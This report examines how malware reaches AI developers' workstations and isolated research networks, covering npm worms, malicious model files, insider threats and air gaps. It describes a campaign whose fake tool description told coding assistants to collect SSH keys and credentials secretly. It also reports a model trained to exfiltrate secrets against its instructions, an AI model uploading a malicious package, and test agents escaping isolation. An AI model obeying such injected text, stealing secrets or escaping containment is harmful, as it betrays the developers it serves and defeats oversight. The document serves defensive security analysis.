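In September 2025 a Trojan on npm began to copy itself from one package to another. It became known as Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency counted more than 500 infected packages that month. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle that its successors share. In general terms it has five steps:

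1. A developer or a build pipeline installs an infected package, and the malware runs.
2. The malware searches the machine for credentials and sends copies to the attackers.
3. If one of the credentials can publish packages, the malware finds out which packages it covers.
4. The malware adds itself to those packages and publishes them as new versions.
5. Other developers and pipelines fetch the new versions, and the cycle begins again on their machines.

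The attackers need to steal only the first account themselves. After that, the worm spreads as fast as automatic updates install it, and it spreads furthest when it infects the computer of someone who maintains many packages.

CanisterWorm infected nearly 50 npm packages in March 2026, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. One version carried a test string in place of working malware, and Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido thought the attackers were testing whether the worm spread before adding a harmful payload. Aikido suspected TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack. TeamPCP had earlier broken into Trivy, a security scanner that many companies use to check software.

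The TanStack attack was part of a larger campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, which began on 29 April 2026 and attacked both npm and PyPI, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Eight days after the TanStack attack, the same campaign hit the @antv packages, which draw charts and diagrams. The attackers took over a single account with publishing rights to more than 500 packages, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem* reported. By then the security company Socket had counted 1,055 malicious versions of 502 packages across the campaign.

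TeamPCP published the worm's source code in May 2026. GitHub soon removed it, but other people had probably made copies, according to IT Pro's *'Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again'*. New variants followed, including ChainDrop, which appeared at the start of August. It began with the account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage package, and spread to 1,381 versions of 444 packages. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September a payload researchers had already documented turned up in four new npm releases despite npm's malware scanning. Publishing the code has probably made this kind of attack possible for people who could not have written the code themselves.

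Install counts in headlines can overstate the damage. The two billion monthly installs in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) measure how popular the packages were before the attack. Many such installs come from build pipelines, which often install the same package repeatedly, and only an install that fetched a malicious version could cause an infection. But even a tiny fraction of two billion installs could include workstations at several AI companies. In the TanStack attack, a worm that did not appear to target AI companies reached two of them by chance.

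### Counts and time windows

News reports of these attacks give different numbers, partly because some count packages and others count versions. The figures below come from the maintainers or from the researchers who counted the packages or versions themselves.

| Attack | Malicious releases | When the attackers published them (UTC) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 84 versions of 42 packages | 11 May 2026, 19:20 to 19:26 | TanStack |
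| @antv | 639 versions of 323 packages | 19 May 2026, about 01:56 to 02:56 | Socket |
| Mastra | 116 packages | 17 June 2026, 01:12 to 01:37 | Mastra's report, relayed by Penligent |

The TanStack figures are the most reliable, since the project searched all 295 of its packages. Three security companies independently reached the same count for @antv, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* gives a window of only 22 minutes and more than 300 packages, so it may describe just the main burst.

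The number of poisoned Mastra packages is less certain. The security companies Wiz and JFrog reached different counts: Wiz also counted 116 packages, published over 27 minutes, while JFrog found 143. Socket found 141 malicious versions, and Corneci reports that the releases continued until 02:36. Penligent suggests that Mastra counted only the packages published with one stolen token, while the researchers counted everything they found in the registry at different times. It seems safe to say that the attackers poisoned well over 100 packages.

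Developers can keep installing malicious versions for hours after attackers finish publishing them, even when the attack is detected quickly. Socket detected half of the @antv versions within about seven minutes, and an outside researcher publicly described the TanStack attack within about half an hour. But npm would not let TanStack withdraw most of the affected versions because other packages depended on them, so the project had to mark them as unsafe and ask npm's security staff to remove them. TanStack estimated that this added hours during which people could still install the malware. Mastra learned of its own attack more than two hours after it began, and dealt with the last known malicious version at 06:57 UTC, nearly six hours after the first.

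Nobody has published a reliable count of the workstations these attacks infected. TanStack's list of open questions included how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

### Model files and safetensors

Researchers download trained models from public collections much as they download packages. Many Python programs have saved models in pickle, a format whose files can run code when loaded. JFrog found malicious pickle files in public model collections in 2024.

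The safetensors format avoids this danger by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A company that accepts only safetensors files removes one of the easiest ways to get a Trojan onto a researcher's machine.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models come with separate Python files that describe an unusual design, and a researcher who agrees to run them is trusting their author as much as the author of any package. The format also doesn't affect how the model behaves. A harmful model was once mainly a danger to people who relied on its answers, but many developers now connect models to tools that run commands, so the model's output can lead to actions on the workstation.

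In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to behave normally in a chat but to copy a secret from its surroundings when it had a tool for running commands. In lab tests, the model sent the secret out despite a block on nearly all network traffic. It did so in all 20 trials in which its instructions prohibited this, and never mentioned it to the user. A stricter filter on the remaining traffic stopped the theft.

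The experiment used one model and a planted secret, and both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for checking packages and models. It does not show that anyone has distributed such a model to real victims, but it undermines the common assumption that a model in a safe format is safe to run. For a company that gives outside models access to a command line, what else that command line can reach matters more than the model's format.

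### Editor extensions and coding assistants

A code editor extension typically runs with the editor's permissions, which are the developer's own. A poisoned version of one such extension, Nx Console, led to the GitHub breach. GlassWorm, a self-spreading Trojan that researchers discovered in editor extensions in 2025, returned in 2026 and affected more than 430 GitHub projects, according to iTnews.

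AI coding assistants are useful to attackers because they already have permission to read a developer's files, write code and often run commands. In February 2026, Socket reported a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, which used 19 npm packages with names similar to those of popular software, including AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the packages worked like the originals but also stole credentials and tried to spread through the victim's projects.

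The SANDWORM_MODE malware also changed the settings of any coding assistant it found, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. It connected the assistant to a fake tool whose description contained hidden instructions. These told the assistant to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets without telling the developer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. The malware separately searched for credentials for language models from nine companies. npm removed the packages, and GitHub and the network company Cloudflare shut down the accounts and services behind them.

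It is unclear how much the hidden instructions added. The malware could already read most of the same files itself, and an assistant may refuse such a request or ask the developer first. The attacker's advantage is probably that an assistant reads files and runs commands all day, so security software is less likely to flag its actions. An assistant may also have access to services the developer has connected, which the malware cannot easily use.

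A coding assistant can also introduce the Trojan. In a 2026 campaign that ReversingLabs, a security company, named PromptMink, an assistant added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project as a dependency. A hurried human developer could easily have done the same, since both tend to judge an unfamiliar package by its name and description. But an assistant can add dependencies much faster than a person can check them, and a developer who approves its work in bulk may never notice a new package. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a case in which an AI system was the source of the malware. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

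## How insiders put malware on workstations, knowingly or not

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems. Many insiders who let malware in mean no harm. The first victim of the attack on the Axios package, for example, was a maintainer who installed a fake component for a video meeting, which gave the attackers control of the package.

### Four kinds of insider

Insiders who bring in malware differ in what they know and whom they are working for. The comparison also includes outsiders who have taken over an employee's identity, because a company's systems treat them as insiders.

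| Kind | Did the company authorise this person? | Does the person know the software is malicious? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived employee | Yes | No | The Mastra employee who, by Mastra's account, clicked a link during a call |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Yes | Usually | An attempted bribe at Tesla in 2020 |
| Planted hire | Yes, under false pretences | Yes | KnowBe4 in 2024 |
| Outsider using an employee's stolen identity | No | Yes | The attacker who stole a CircleCI engineer's session cookie |

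A Trojan is necessary only for the deceived employee. The other insiders will run malicious software knowingly, so it doesn't have to be hidden from them.

A recruiter may offer an employee money to install malware. In August 2020 US prosecutors charged Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, with offering a Russian-speaking Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. Kriuchkov's group planned to copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021.

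Most recruiters are probably less blunt. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, said in an interview that they build a story around what the employee already believes (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive might meet a recruiter posing as a journalist who wants to report on what a model can do. The recruiter starts by asking for trivial favours and, once the employee begins to refuse, threatens to reveal the earlier ones. Some states threaten the employee's relatives instead.

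Installing a program is a small favour by these standards, and the employee who does it may be partly recruited and partly deceived. Someone who runs a "secure messaging tool" for a journalist, for example, knows that the company would object but may not know that the tool copies files.

A planted hire works for the attacker from the first day. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account took a similar approach, but joined an outside project, XZ Utils, rather than the company they hoped to reach.

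### What activity logs record

Network logs typically record the account, device, time and action, but not who was typing or why. When the attacker used the CircleCI engineer's cookie, the activity appeared under the engineer's name. If an outsider works through malware on the employee's own laptop, the device and network address also match the employee's. The attackers at Safe matched the developer's working hours too.

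An investigator can check the logs for unusual behaviour, such as an account opening files that its owner has never needed. This shows that something is wrong, but not whether the employee is stealing the files or someone else is using the account.

RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders or get into employees' devices. A company can therefore limit what each account may do without first deciding how far it trusts its staff. However, logs alone are weak grounds for accusing anyone, because such an attacker may have been using the account.

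### The fake engineer at KnowBe4

KnowBe4, a US company that trains other companies' staff in security, hired a North Korean operative in 2024 and published an account within days. According to *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), the company had advertised for a software engineer on its internal AI team. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity and submitted a stock photograph altered with AI. Staff confirmed in four video interviews that the applicant matched the photograph. The background check found nothing wrong because it examined the real American's record.

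KnowBe4 sent the new engineer a Mac. On the evening of 15 July 2024, the company's endpoint detection and response software, which records what programs do on a computer, raised an alarm. The user was altering session history files, transferring potentially harmful files and running unauthorised software. The user had downloaded the malware using a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

When the security team asked what was happening, the engineer, a planted hire, posed as a deceived employee and claimed that following a guide to fix a slow router might have caused a compromise. The engineer then declined a call and stopped replying, and the team isolated the laptop about 25 minutes after the first alerts. KnowBe4 reported that it had lost no data. New staff there start with restricted access and cannot reach production systems.

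It is unclear what the malware was for. Sjouwerman explains that workers in this scheme usually do the job and collect the salary, and loading malware on arrival puts both at risk. KnowBe4's quick detection may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a company would notice a planted hire who worked for a year before loading malware. During that year, the only warning signs would be things like the delivery address, which in these schemes differs from where the worker is supposed to live.

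### North Korean remote workers

The KnowBe4 engineer was part of a large operation in which North Korea sends or directs IT workers to take remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. The employer ships a laptop to a "laptop farm", a house or office where an accomplice keeps many such laptops running, and the worker controls it from abroad, often at night to match American office hours. *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024), from the news site Axios (unrelated to the software package), reports that many candidates also use AI tools to disguise their voices or change their appearance on calls. US sanctions bar companies from hiring people in North Korea, so a deceived employer may also have broken the law.

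US prosecutors have attributed $17 million and more than 300 affected companies to scams of this kind, according to ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. These figures match the case of Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and charges over a separate scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 US companies. In November 2025, it announced five guilty pleas in cases affecting more than 136 companies.

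KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere* estimates that thousands of organisations have probably hired such workers. KnowBe4 sells training against this sort of fraud, so it has a reason to estimate high. But prosecutors can count only the schemes they have uncovered, and many employers would rather quietly dismiss a suspicious worker than report one.

Some of these workers have ended up near AI development. In the scheme that prosecutors described in June 2025, one worker accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, including export-controlled technical data. Okta, which makes login software, reported in September 2025 that it had linked more than 130 false identities to over 6,500 job interviews at about 5,000 companies, and that interviews at AI companies had risen since 2023. The workers may be after AI secrets, but they could equally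 be going where the well-paid remote jobs are. No public case seems to involve a North Korean worker inside the research network of a leading AI developer.

### Coding tests from fake recruiters

North Korean groups also pose as employers. A fake recruiter contacts a developer on LinkedIn about an attractive job and, after some friendly discussion, sends a coding test, which is a small software project with a bug to fix or a feature to add. The developer has to run the project to complete the test, and running it starts a Trojan hidden in the code or one of its dependencies.

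Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks named this campaign Contagious Interview in 2023. In October 2025 Socket counted 338 malicious npm packages linked to it, which had been downloaded more than 50,000 times in total, and found nearly 200 more the following month. As with other install counts, the number of infected developers is certainly lower than the number of downloads.

A coding test for job applicants is a good disguise for malware aimed at developers, because employers do set such tests and candidates expect to run unfamiliar code under time pressure. Many will use a work laptop because it has the right tools. A developer who later becomes suspicious may hesitate to tell the security team, since that means admitting to a job search.

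A case the FBI described in December 2024 shows how this can harm an employer. In March 2024, a fake recruiter sent a "pre-employment test" to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes software for managing cryptocurrency. The test compromised the employee, and by late May the attackers were using session cookies to impersonate that person in Ginco's communications system. They then probably altered a genuine payment request from a Ginco customer, the exchange DMM Bitcoin, which lost about $308 million.

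The attackers want money, so they have mainly targeted cryptocurrency developers, but their method doesn't depend on cryptocurrency. AI researchers get many unsolicited job offers, and a hiring test that asked them to load a model and improve a training script would look normal.

### The Google trade-secrets case

An insider who can already copy the files has little need for malware. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. Google had given Ding access to this information for his job.

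While employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. By then he had downloaded the material to his own computer.

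A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he did the copying, that it would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

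Ding copied files for about a year, and Google took several more months to find out. The KnowBe4 engineer ran malware and lost use of the laptop within half an hour. Two cases at different companies don't prove much, but they fit the expectation that malware is noticed sooner than file copying, because a developer's normal work includes reading files but not loading malware.

### When malware helps an insider

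Malware is worth the extra risk to an insider who wants something that ordinary access doesn't provide, such as an effect that lasts after the insider has left. A company normally closes a departing employee's accounts and takes back the laptop, but it may not find a program left on a server. Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, wrote a program that locked thousands of colleagues out of their employer's systems when the company disabled his account in 2019. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2025. Lu wanted to cause damage, but a hidden program could also preserve access for a thief.

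Malware can also give insiders access they don't already have. A researcher who cannot read the weight store may work with someone who can, and colleagues tend to install each other's tools without much thought. A Trojan in a shared script for plotting results would run with the permissions of everyone who used it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates that a criminal group or insider has more than an 80 per cent chance of expanding illegitimate access in this general way at a company with only basic protections.

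Malware also gives an insider deniability. Someone who copies files by hand has to explain why, but someone who "accidentally" installs a poisoned package that copies them looks like another victim of a supply-chain attack. With so many genuine victims in 2026, investigators would find this hard to disprove. The KnowBe4 engineer's story about the router failed partly because the engineer would not come to the phone.

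Malware also reduces what an outside recruiter needs from an insider. The Tesla employee would only have had to provide access, because the attackers would have found and removed the valuable data themselves.

### How RAND's experts rated the human routes

In 2024 RAND scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance that a single operation brings the attacker closer to the model weights held by an average technology company with basic protections. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent.

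| Method | OC1: amateur | OC2: professional | OC3: criminal group or insider | OC4: capable state, standard operation | OC5: top state, priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a new hire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Deceiving an employee is by far the most accessible of these methods. RAND estimates that even an amateur has about a 50% chance of success. The scores are based on experts' opinions, not measured outcomes, and RAND reports that those opinions varied widely for human intelligence methods.

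The scores for planted hires now look too low, at least for companies that hire remotely. RAND assumed an attacker who trains outstanding candidates at great expense. The North Korean scheme needs only a stolen identity, an edited photograph and someone to look after the laptop. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers could not write basic code without AI and were using its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the job. Getting hired is only the first step towards reaching the weights, which is what the scores measure, but that step has become much cheaper.

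Human routes ranked even higher in RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that workshop participants consistently treated these routes as the top concern and rated them highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The higher ranking may reflect the study's subject rather than a growing danger, because insights leak through conversation far more easily than weights do. For malware on workstations, the 2024 scores for deceiving staff are probably the better guide.

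### Vetting and monitoring

Checks before hiring and monitoring afterwards can both miss insiders. KnowBe4's background check passed a stolen identity because it covered the named American's record but didn't verify that the applicant was that American. Checking new employees' identity documents in person would address this at little cost. Ding joined Google in 2019, about three years before the copying began, so a check at hiring might have found nothing. Monitoring had a better chance of catching him, but door records alone would have wrongly shown him in the office while he was in China.

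RAND's measures become more intrusive as the attacker becomes more capable. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose screening new staff and using software that flags unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds surveillance of staff who handle critical insights, covering their movements in buildings, their travel, and the content of their communications. Those with the most sensitive access must also report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Level 5 may require staff to live on site. It limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine access for foreign nationals.

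The privacy objection is strongest at the upper levels, where an employer would read messages and record friendships. Such monitoring could also expose employees trying to report wrongdoing by the company, which is presumably one reason RAND includes protection for whistleblowers starting at level 2.

Monitoring on this scale could also weaken security. As Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, colleagues often suspect a compromised insider, and the company may not find out in time unless they report it. The Tesla plot failed because an employee reported it. Staff who think the security team suspects them will probably be slower to admit running a strange coding test.

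False alarms are a problem even for good detection software. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are hostile, and its software flags both of them along with one per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 22 people, 20 of them innocent. If managers then use nationality to decide whom to investigate first, the burden will fall on foreign-born researchers.

The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias. The department conceded that the programme had created a perception of unfair treatment. Such a perception would affect AI companies more than most. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States.

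Nationality is also a poor guide to who will bring in malware. North Korean workers pose as Americans when they apply for jobs. At Tesla, a rule that treated ties to Russia as a warning sign would have cast suspicion on the person who exposed the plot. However, some governments can threaten an employee's relatives who live within their reach, and the employee can do little about that. This is at least as much a reason to support such employees and give them a safe way to report threats as it is to exclude them.

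Reducing the number of people with sensitive access avoids many of these difficulties, because it applies to everyone and doesn't require the company to judge character. In an example Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, 50 people can copy the weights and each has a 98 per cent chance of not doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is then almost two-thirds. With ten people, it falls to about 18 per cent. This assumes each person chooses independently, and the 98 per cent is only illustrative, but a shorter list lowers the risk whatever the exact figure.

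Experts disagree about how much vetting is worthwhile. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as an area where governments and companies should cooperate, but its participants did not place it among the ten most important areas. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, supporters and sceptics of strict measures generally agreed that the threat was real and the burden heavy, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little part in assessing them.

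## How malware crosses into an isolated network

An attacker who controls a developer workstation may still have to reach the machines that train models and store weights. Companies make this harder by isolating the research network. Isolation can mean several quite different arrangements, all of which let something through.

### Degrees of isolation

| Arrangement | How it works | What still passes between workstation and research network |
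|---|---|---|
| Segmented network | Firewalls, which permit some connections and block the rest, stand between parts of one larger network | Logins, code, packages, results and anything else the rules permit |
| Controlled intermediate machine | Researchers log in to one closely watched machine, often called a jump host, and go on from there | Keystrokes and screen output, and usually some files |
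| One-way transfer | A data diode, a device through which data can physically travel in only one direction, joins the two sides | Code and data going in, or results and logs coming out, but not both over the same link |
| Full air gap | No data connection joins the research network to any other | Whatever people carry across on drives, discs or new equipment |

A data diode's protection depends on which way it points. If it points inwards, malware can enter with imported code but cannot send anything back through the diode, so the diode protects the secrecy of the weights better than it protects the code. If it points outwards, nothing can enter through it, but the company needs another way to import code. Installing one in each direction restores a two-way connection, although a slower one that is easier to inspect.

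Writers use the term "air gap" loosely. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* reserves it for networks that information can enter or leave only by hand. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, also counts logical separation, and lists dedicated communication channels among the ways to move data in and out. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, applies it to a network that intruders reached over ordinary internal connections. If a company says it has air-gapped its weights, it is useful to ask what still crosses the gap and how.

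Networks also have connections that nobody intended. According to RAND, many secret and top-secret government networks run automatic tests to see whether they can reach the internet. One expert RAND consulted put the number of unintended communication events on such networks at about 300 a year, though it is unclear how many networks that figure covers. Malware already inside can wait for such an event, or an attacker can provoke one by disrupting an important service in the hope that hurried staff will connect debugging equipment from outside. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

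A full air gap would be especially awkward for an AI company, because a model that serves the public has to run on machines the public can reach. RAND recommends a completely isolated network only at SL5, its highest security level, and even there makes an exception for weights in production use. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet meet that level. Today's research networks are probably segmented, with jump hosts in front of the more sensitive parts.

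### The argument from imports

Isolation would keep malware out of a research network if the network didn't have to import code, data and updates. Some of these imports pass through machines exposed to the internet, and no inspection can reliably catch every malicious item. A company that relies on isolation alone will therefore let malware in eventually, though each step of this argument is open to challenge.

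A company could sharply cut its imports by building its software inside the research network from source code that its own staff have reviewed. This would have defeated the attacks on XZ Utils and SolarWinds, because in both cases the source code in the repository did not produce a working backdoor by itself.

Source code still has to be imported, though, and it is hard to review. RAND warns that basic machine learning tools, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA, can have too many dependencies, or designs too flexible, to be reliably secure. Nvidia supplies much of CUDA, the software that lets programs use its processors, as finished programs without the source code. The company also needs a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose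 source was clean. It could also insert the same tampering into any new compiler it was used to build, even from clean source. The company therefore has to trust at least one tool from outside.

Refusing all updates leaves known flaws permanently unpatched. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led a study of attacks on air-gapped networks by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), warned that an air gap does not stop attackers "from preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits". Researchers also need terabytes of new training data, which is more than anyone can read.

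The second step, exposure to the internet, is easier to prevent. A company can set up a dedicated import station, a computer used only to fetch, check and copy items for the research network. Nobody reads email or browses the web on it, and staff can wipe it after each use. Files imported this way don't pass through researchers' laptops, so a Trojan on a laptop cannot tamper with them.

An import station does not protect against a package that someone poisoned before the station fetched it, or against malware in the researchers' own code, which starts on their workstations. To address the second problem, the company would have to make researchers write code on computers inside the isolated network and use a second computer for email and the web, as people who work with classified information commonly do. Researchers would lose web searches and online coding assistants there, although an AI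 company, unlike most employers, could run its own model inside the network as a replacement. A company willing to accept the inconvenience could mostly prevent malware on internet-connected workstations from crossing into the isolated network.

In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, proved that no inspection tool can detect viruses perfectly. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself. The program would attack if the detector classified it as harmless and do nothing if the detector classified it as harmful, so the detector would be wrong either way.

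Cohen's proof matters less in practice than it may seem, because a company can reject everything doubtful and accept losing some good software. Research code is a bigger difficulty because it changes every day, and a few malicious lines can look like ordinary ones. Simple data is much easier to handle than code, because the company can convert each incoming picture or table into a plain format and discard the original, much as it can convert model weights to safetensors.

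Signing avoids the need to recognise malicious items. The research network accepts only items with a trusted party's digital signature, which shows who signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This is good protection against a Trojan that alters files on their way in. However, a signature does not show that an item was harmless when it was signed. SolarWinds' customers received signed updates that already contained malware. An attacker may also have stolen the signing key. Parts of the Stuxnet worm carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

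A company can make it rare and difficult for malware to enter an isolated network, but cannot rule it out. A thief also needs a way to get data out, but a saboteur needs only entry, because malware that reaches an air-gapped cluster can spoil a training run or weaken a safeguard without contacting the attacker.

### Crossing through remote sessions and shared services

When a researcher logs in to the cluster from a workstation, malware on that workstation may be able to send its own commands through the same session. The firewall permits the connection, and at a jump host the activity appears to come from an approved user.

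In June 2026, the security company Sygnia described a long-running intrusion of this kind, which it named Operation Highland. The attackers, a group linked to China that Sygnia calls Velvet Ant, got into a part of a large organisation's network that had no direct internet connection. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, reports that they started on internet-facing systems and then moved across the rest of the organisation's network. According to The Hacker News (2026), they passed commands through a compromised web server to open remote sessions inside the isolated part.

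The Velvet Ant attackers had also altered the programs that check logins on many of the organisation's Linux machines. Some of the altered programs recorded the usernames and passwords of people logging in, so resetting passwords would have given the attackers the new ones. The oldest traces were almost ten years old.

Isolation made the clean-up harder because, as Mitchell explains, most affected machines could not download clean replacements. A faulty replacement could also have locked administrators out of live systems, so Sygnia built a laboratory copy to rehearse the repair. The published accounts describe an attack through servers, so the case does not show malware spreading from a developer's laptop. But a researcher's laptop that can open sessions on a cluster would provide the same kind of route into an isolated network.

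Malware can cross without a direct connection between the workstation and the cluster if both use the same service, such as a package mirror, a login server, a backup system or a monitoring product like SolarWinds' Orion. If a poisoned package gets into the mirror, the cluster downloads it from a trusted source. An attacker who takes over the login server can create access to both sides. The company can run separate copies of these services inside the research network and update them in batches after a delay. This removes the live link, but the updates are still imports and can carry malware in.

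### Crossing by drive, and in the researcher's own code

Removable media can carry malware across even a full air gap. Malware on a connected computer copies itself to a drive, someone carries the drive to an isolated computer, and the malware runs there, either because the person opens a disguised file or because of a flaw in the operating system. A ban on memory sticks does not cover everything that people plug in. For example, RAND found USB cables on sale for $180 with a hidden chip that gives an outsider control of the computer.

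Malware can also cross inside code that a researcher writes on a workstation and later runs on the research network. A Trojan on the workstation might change a file in the researcher's project or add a package to its dependencies. The researcher then submits the project, or copies it to a drive, and a training job runs it hours or weeks later. This needs no live connection, and by the time the code runs, the attacker may be offline and the company may already have cleaned the workstation.

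An isolated AI cluster is more exposed to malware than an isolated office network. To infect an office computer, attackers have to trick someone into running a program or find a flaw that runs it for them. Researchers routinely run new code on a cluster, and that code may have permission to read model weights. The main obstacle to malware is review by a colleague, but much experimental code is never reviewed.

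The attacker cannot see inside the isolated network. If the cluster is set up differently from what the attacker expected, the malicious code may fail or cause an error that someone investigates, and the attacker can correct it only through another delivery. The malware also needs a way to get stolen data out. Researchers routinely bring charts, logs and error messages back to their workstations, and these files could carry a password or a description of a training method, but hardly terabytes of weights.

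### Agent.btz

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz infected US military computers, including some on a classified network. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the attack in 2010 and said it began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

Accounts differ on where the agent.btz drive came from. In RAND's version, someone found it in a car park on the base. The title of Antipov (2026), *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, translates as "Fourteen months of disgrace for the Pentagon after a trip to a nearby kiosk for flash drives". The Washington Post reported in 2011 that officials thought it most likely that somebody in Afghanistan had used the same drive in an internet café and in a classified computer.

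These versions describe different kinds of attack. If the drive was lying in a car park or on sale outside a base, the attackers probably put it there for soldiers to find. If it came from an internet café, the worm may have reached a classified network without anyone targeting that network. A company that prepares only for attackers who have studied its network would overlook untargeted infections like the one in the café version.

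The malware on the classified network tried to contact the attackers over the internet but could not reach them. According to the Post, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the infection because of those attempts. Any attempt to reach the outside is suspicious on an isolated network, whereas one more connection may go unnoticed in the heavy traffic of an ordinary office network. No public account establishes how much classified data, if any, the attackers obtained.

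Guri notes that the Department of Defense responded by banning flash drives on its computers. The department relaxed the ban in 2010. The attack also led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

### Stuxnet and its contractors

Stuxnet was a worm built to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Reporters and researchers have widely attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has officially admitted responsibility.

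Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010. According to the Hindustan Times, Symantec analyzed the worm and found that it exploited a flaw that let it run from an infected drive without anyone launching it.

The attackers relied on outsiders who had legitimate business at the Natanz plant. RAND cites reports by Yahoo News that the operation set up several front companies to get a mechanic into the plant, where he allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The attackers also hacked five of the plant's suppliers, and in 2014 the security company Kaspersky identified the worm's first known victims as five Iranian companies that worked on industrial control systems. The mechanic apparently knew he was planting the worm, but the suppliers' engineers presumably would have carried it in unknowingly during an ordinary job.

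An early version of Stuxnet spread only through the project files of Step 7, the Siemens software in which engineers write instructions for industrial machinery. An engineer who prepared a project on an infected computer and then opened it inside the plant carried the worm in with it. This is probably the closest public precedent for malicious code that travels inside a researcher's own work. Contractors also bring files and equipment into AI companies, including the firms that install their processors and maintain their data centres.

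Stuxnet is a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker could do, because it used several previously unknown flaws and required detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery. But much of that effort went into making the worm run unaided on the right computers and cause physical damage, and someone who wanted to spoil a training run would not need to do either.

### Seventeen frameworks and two later campaigns

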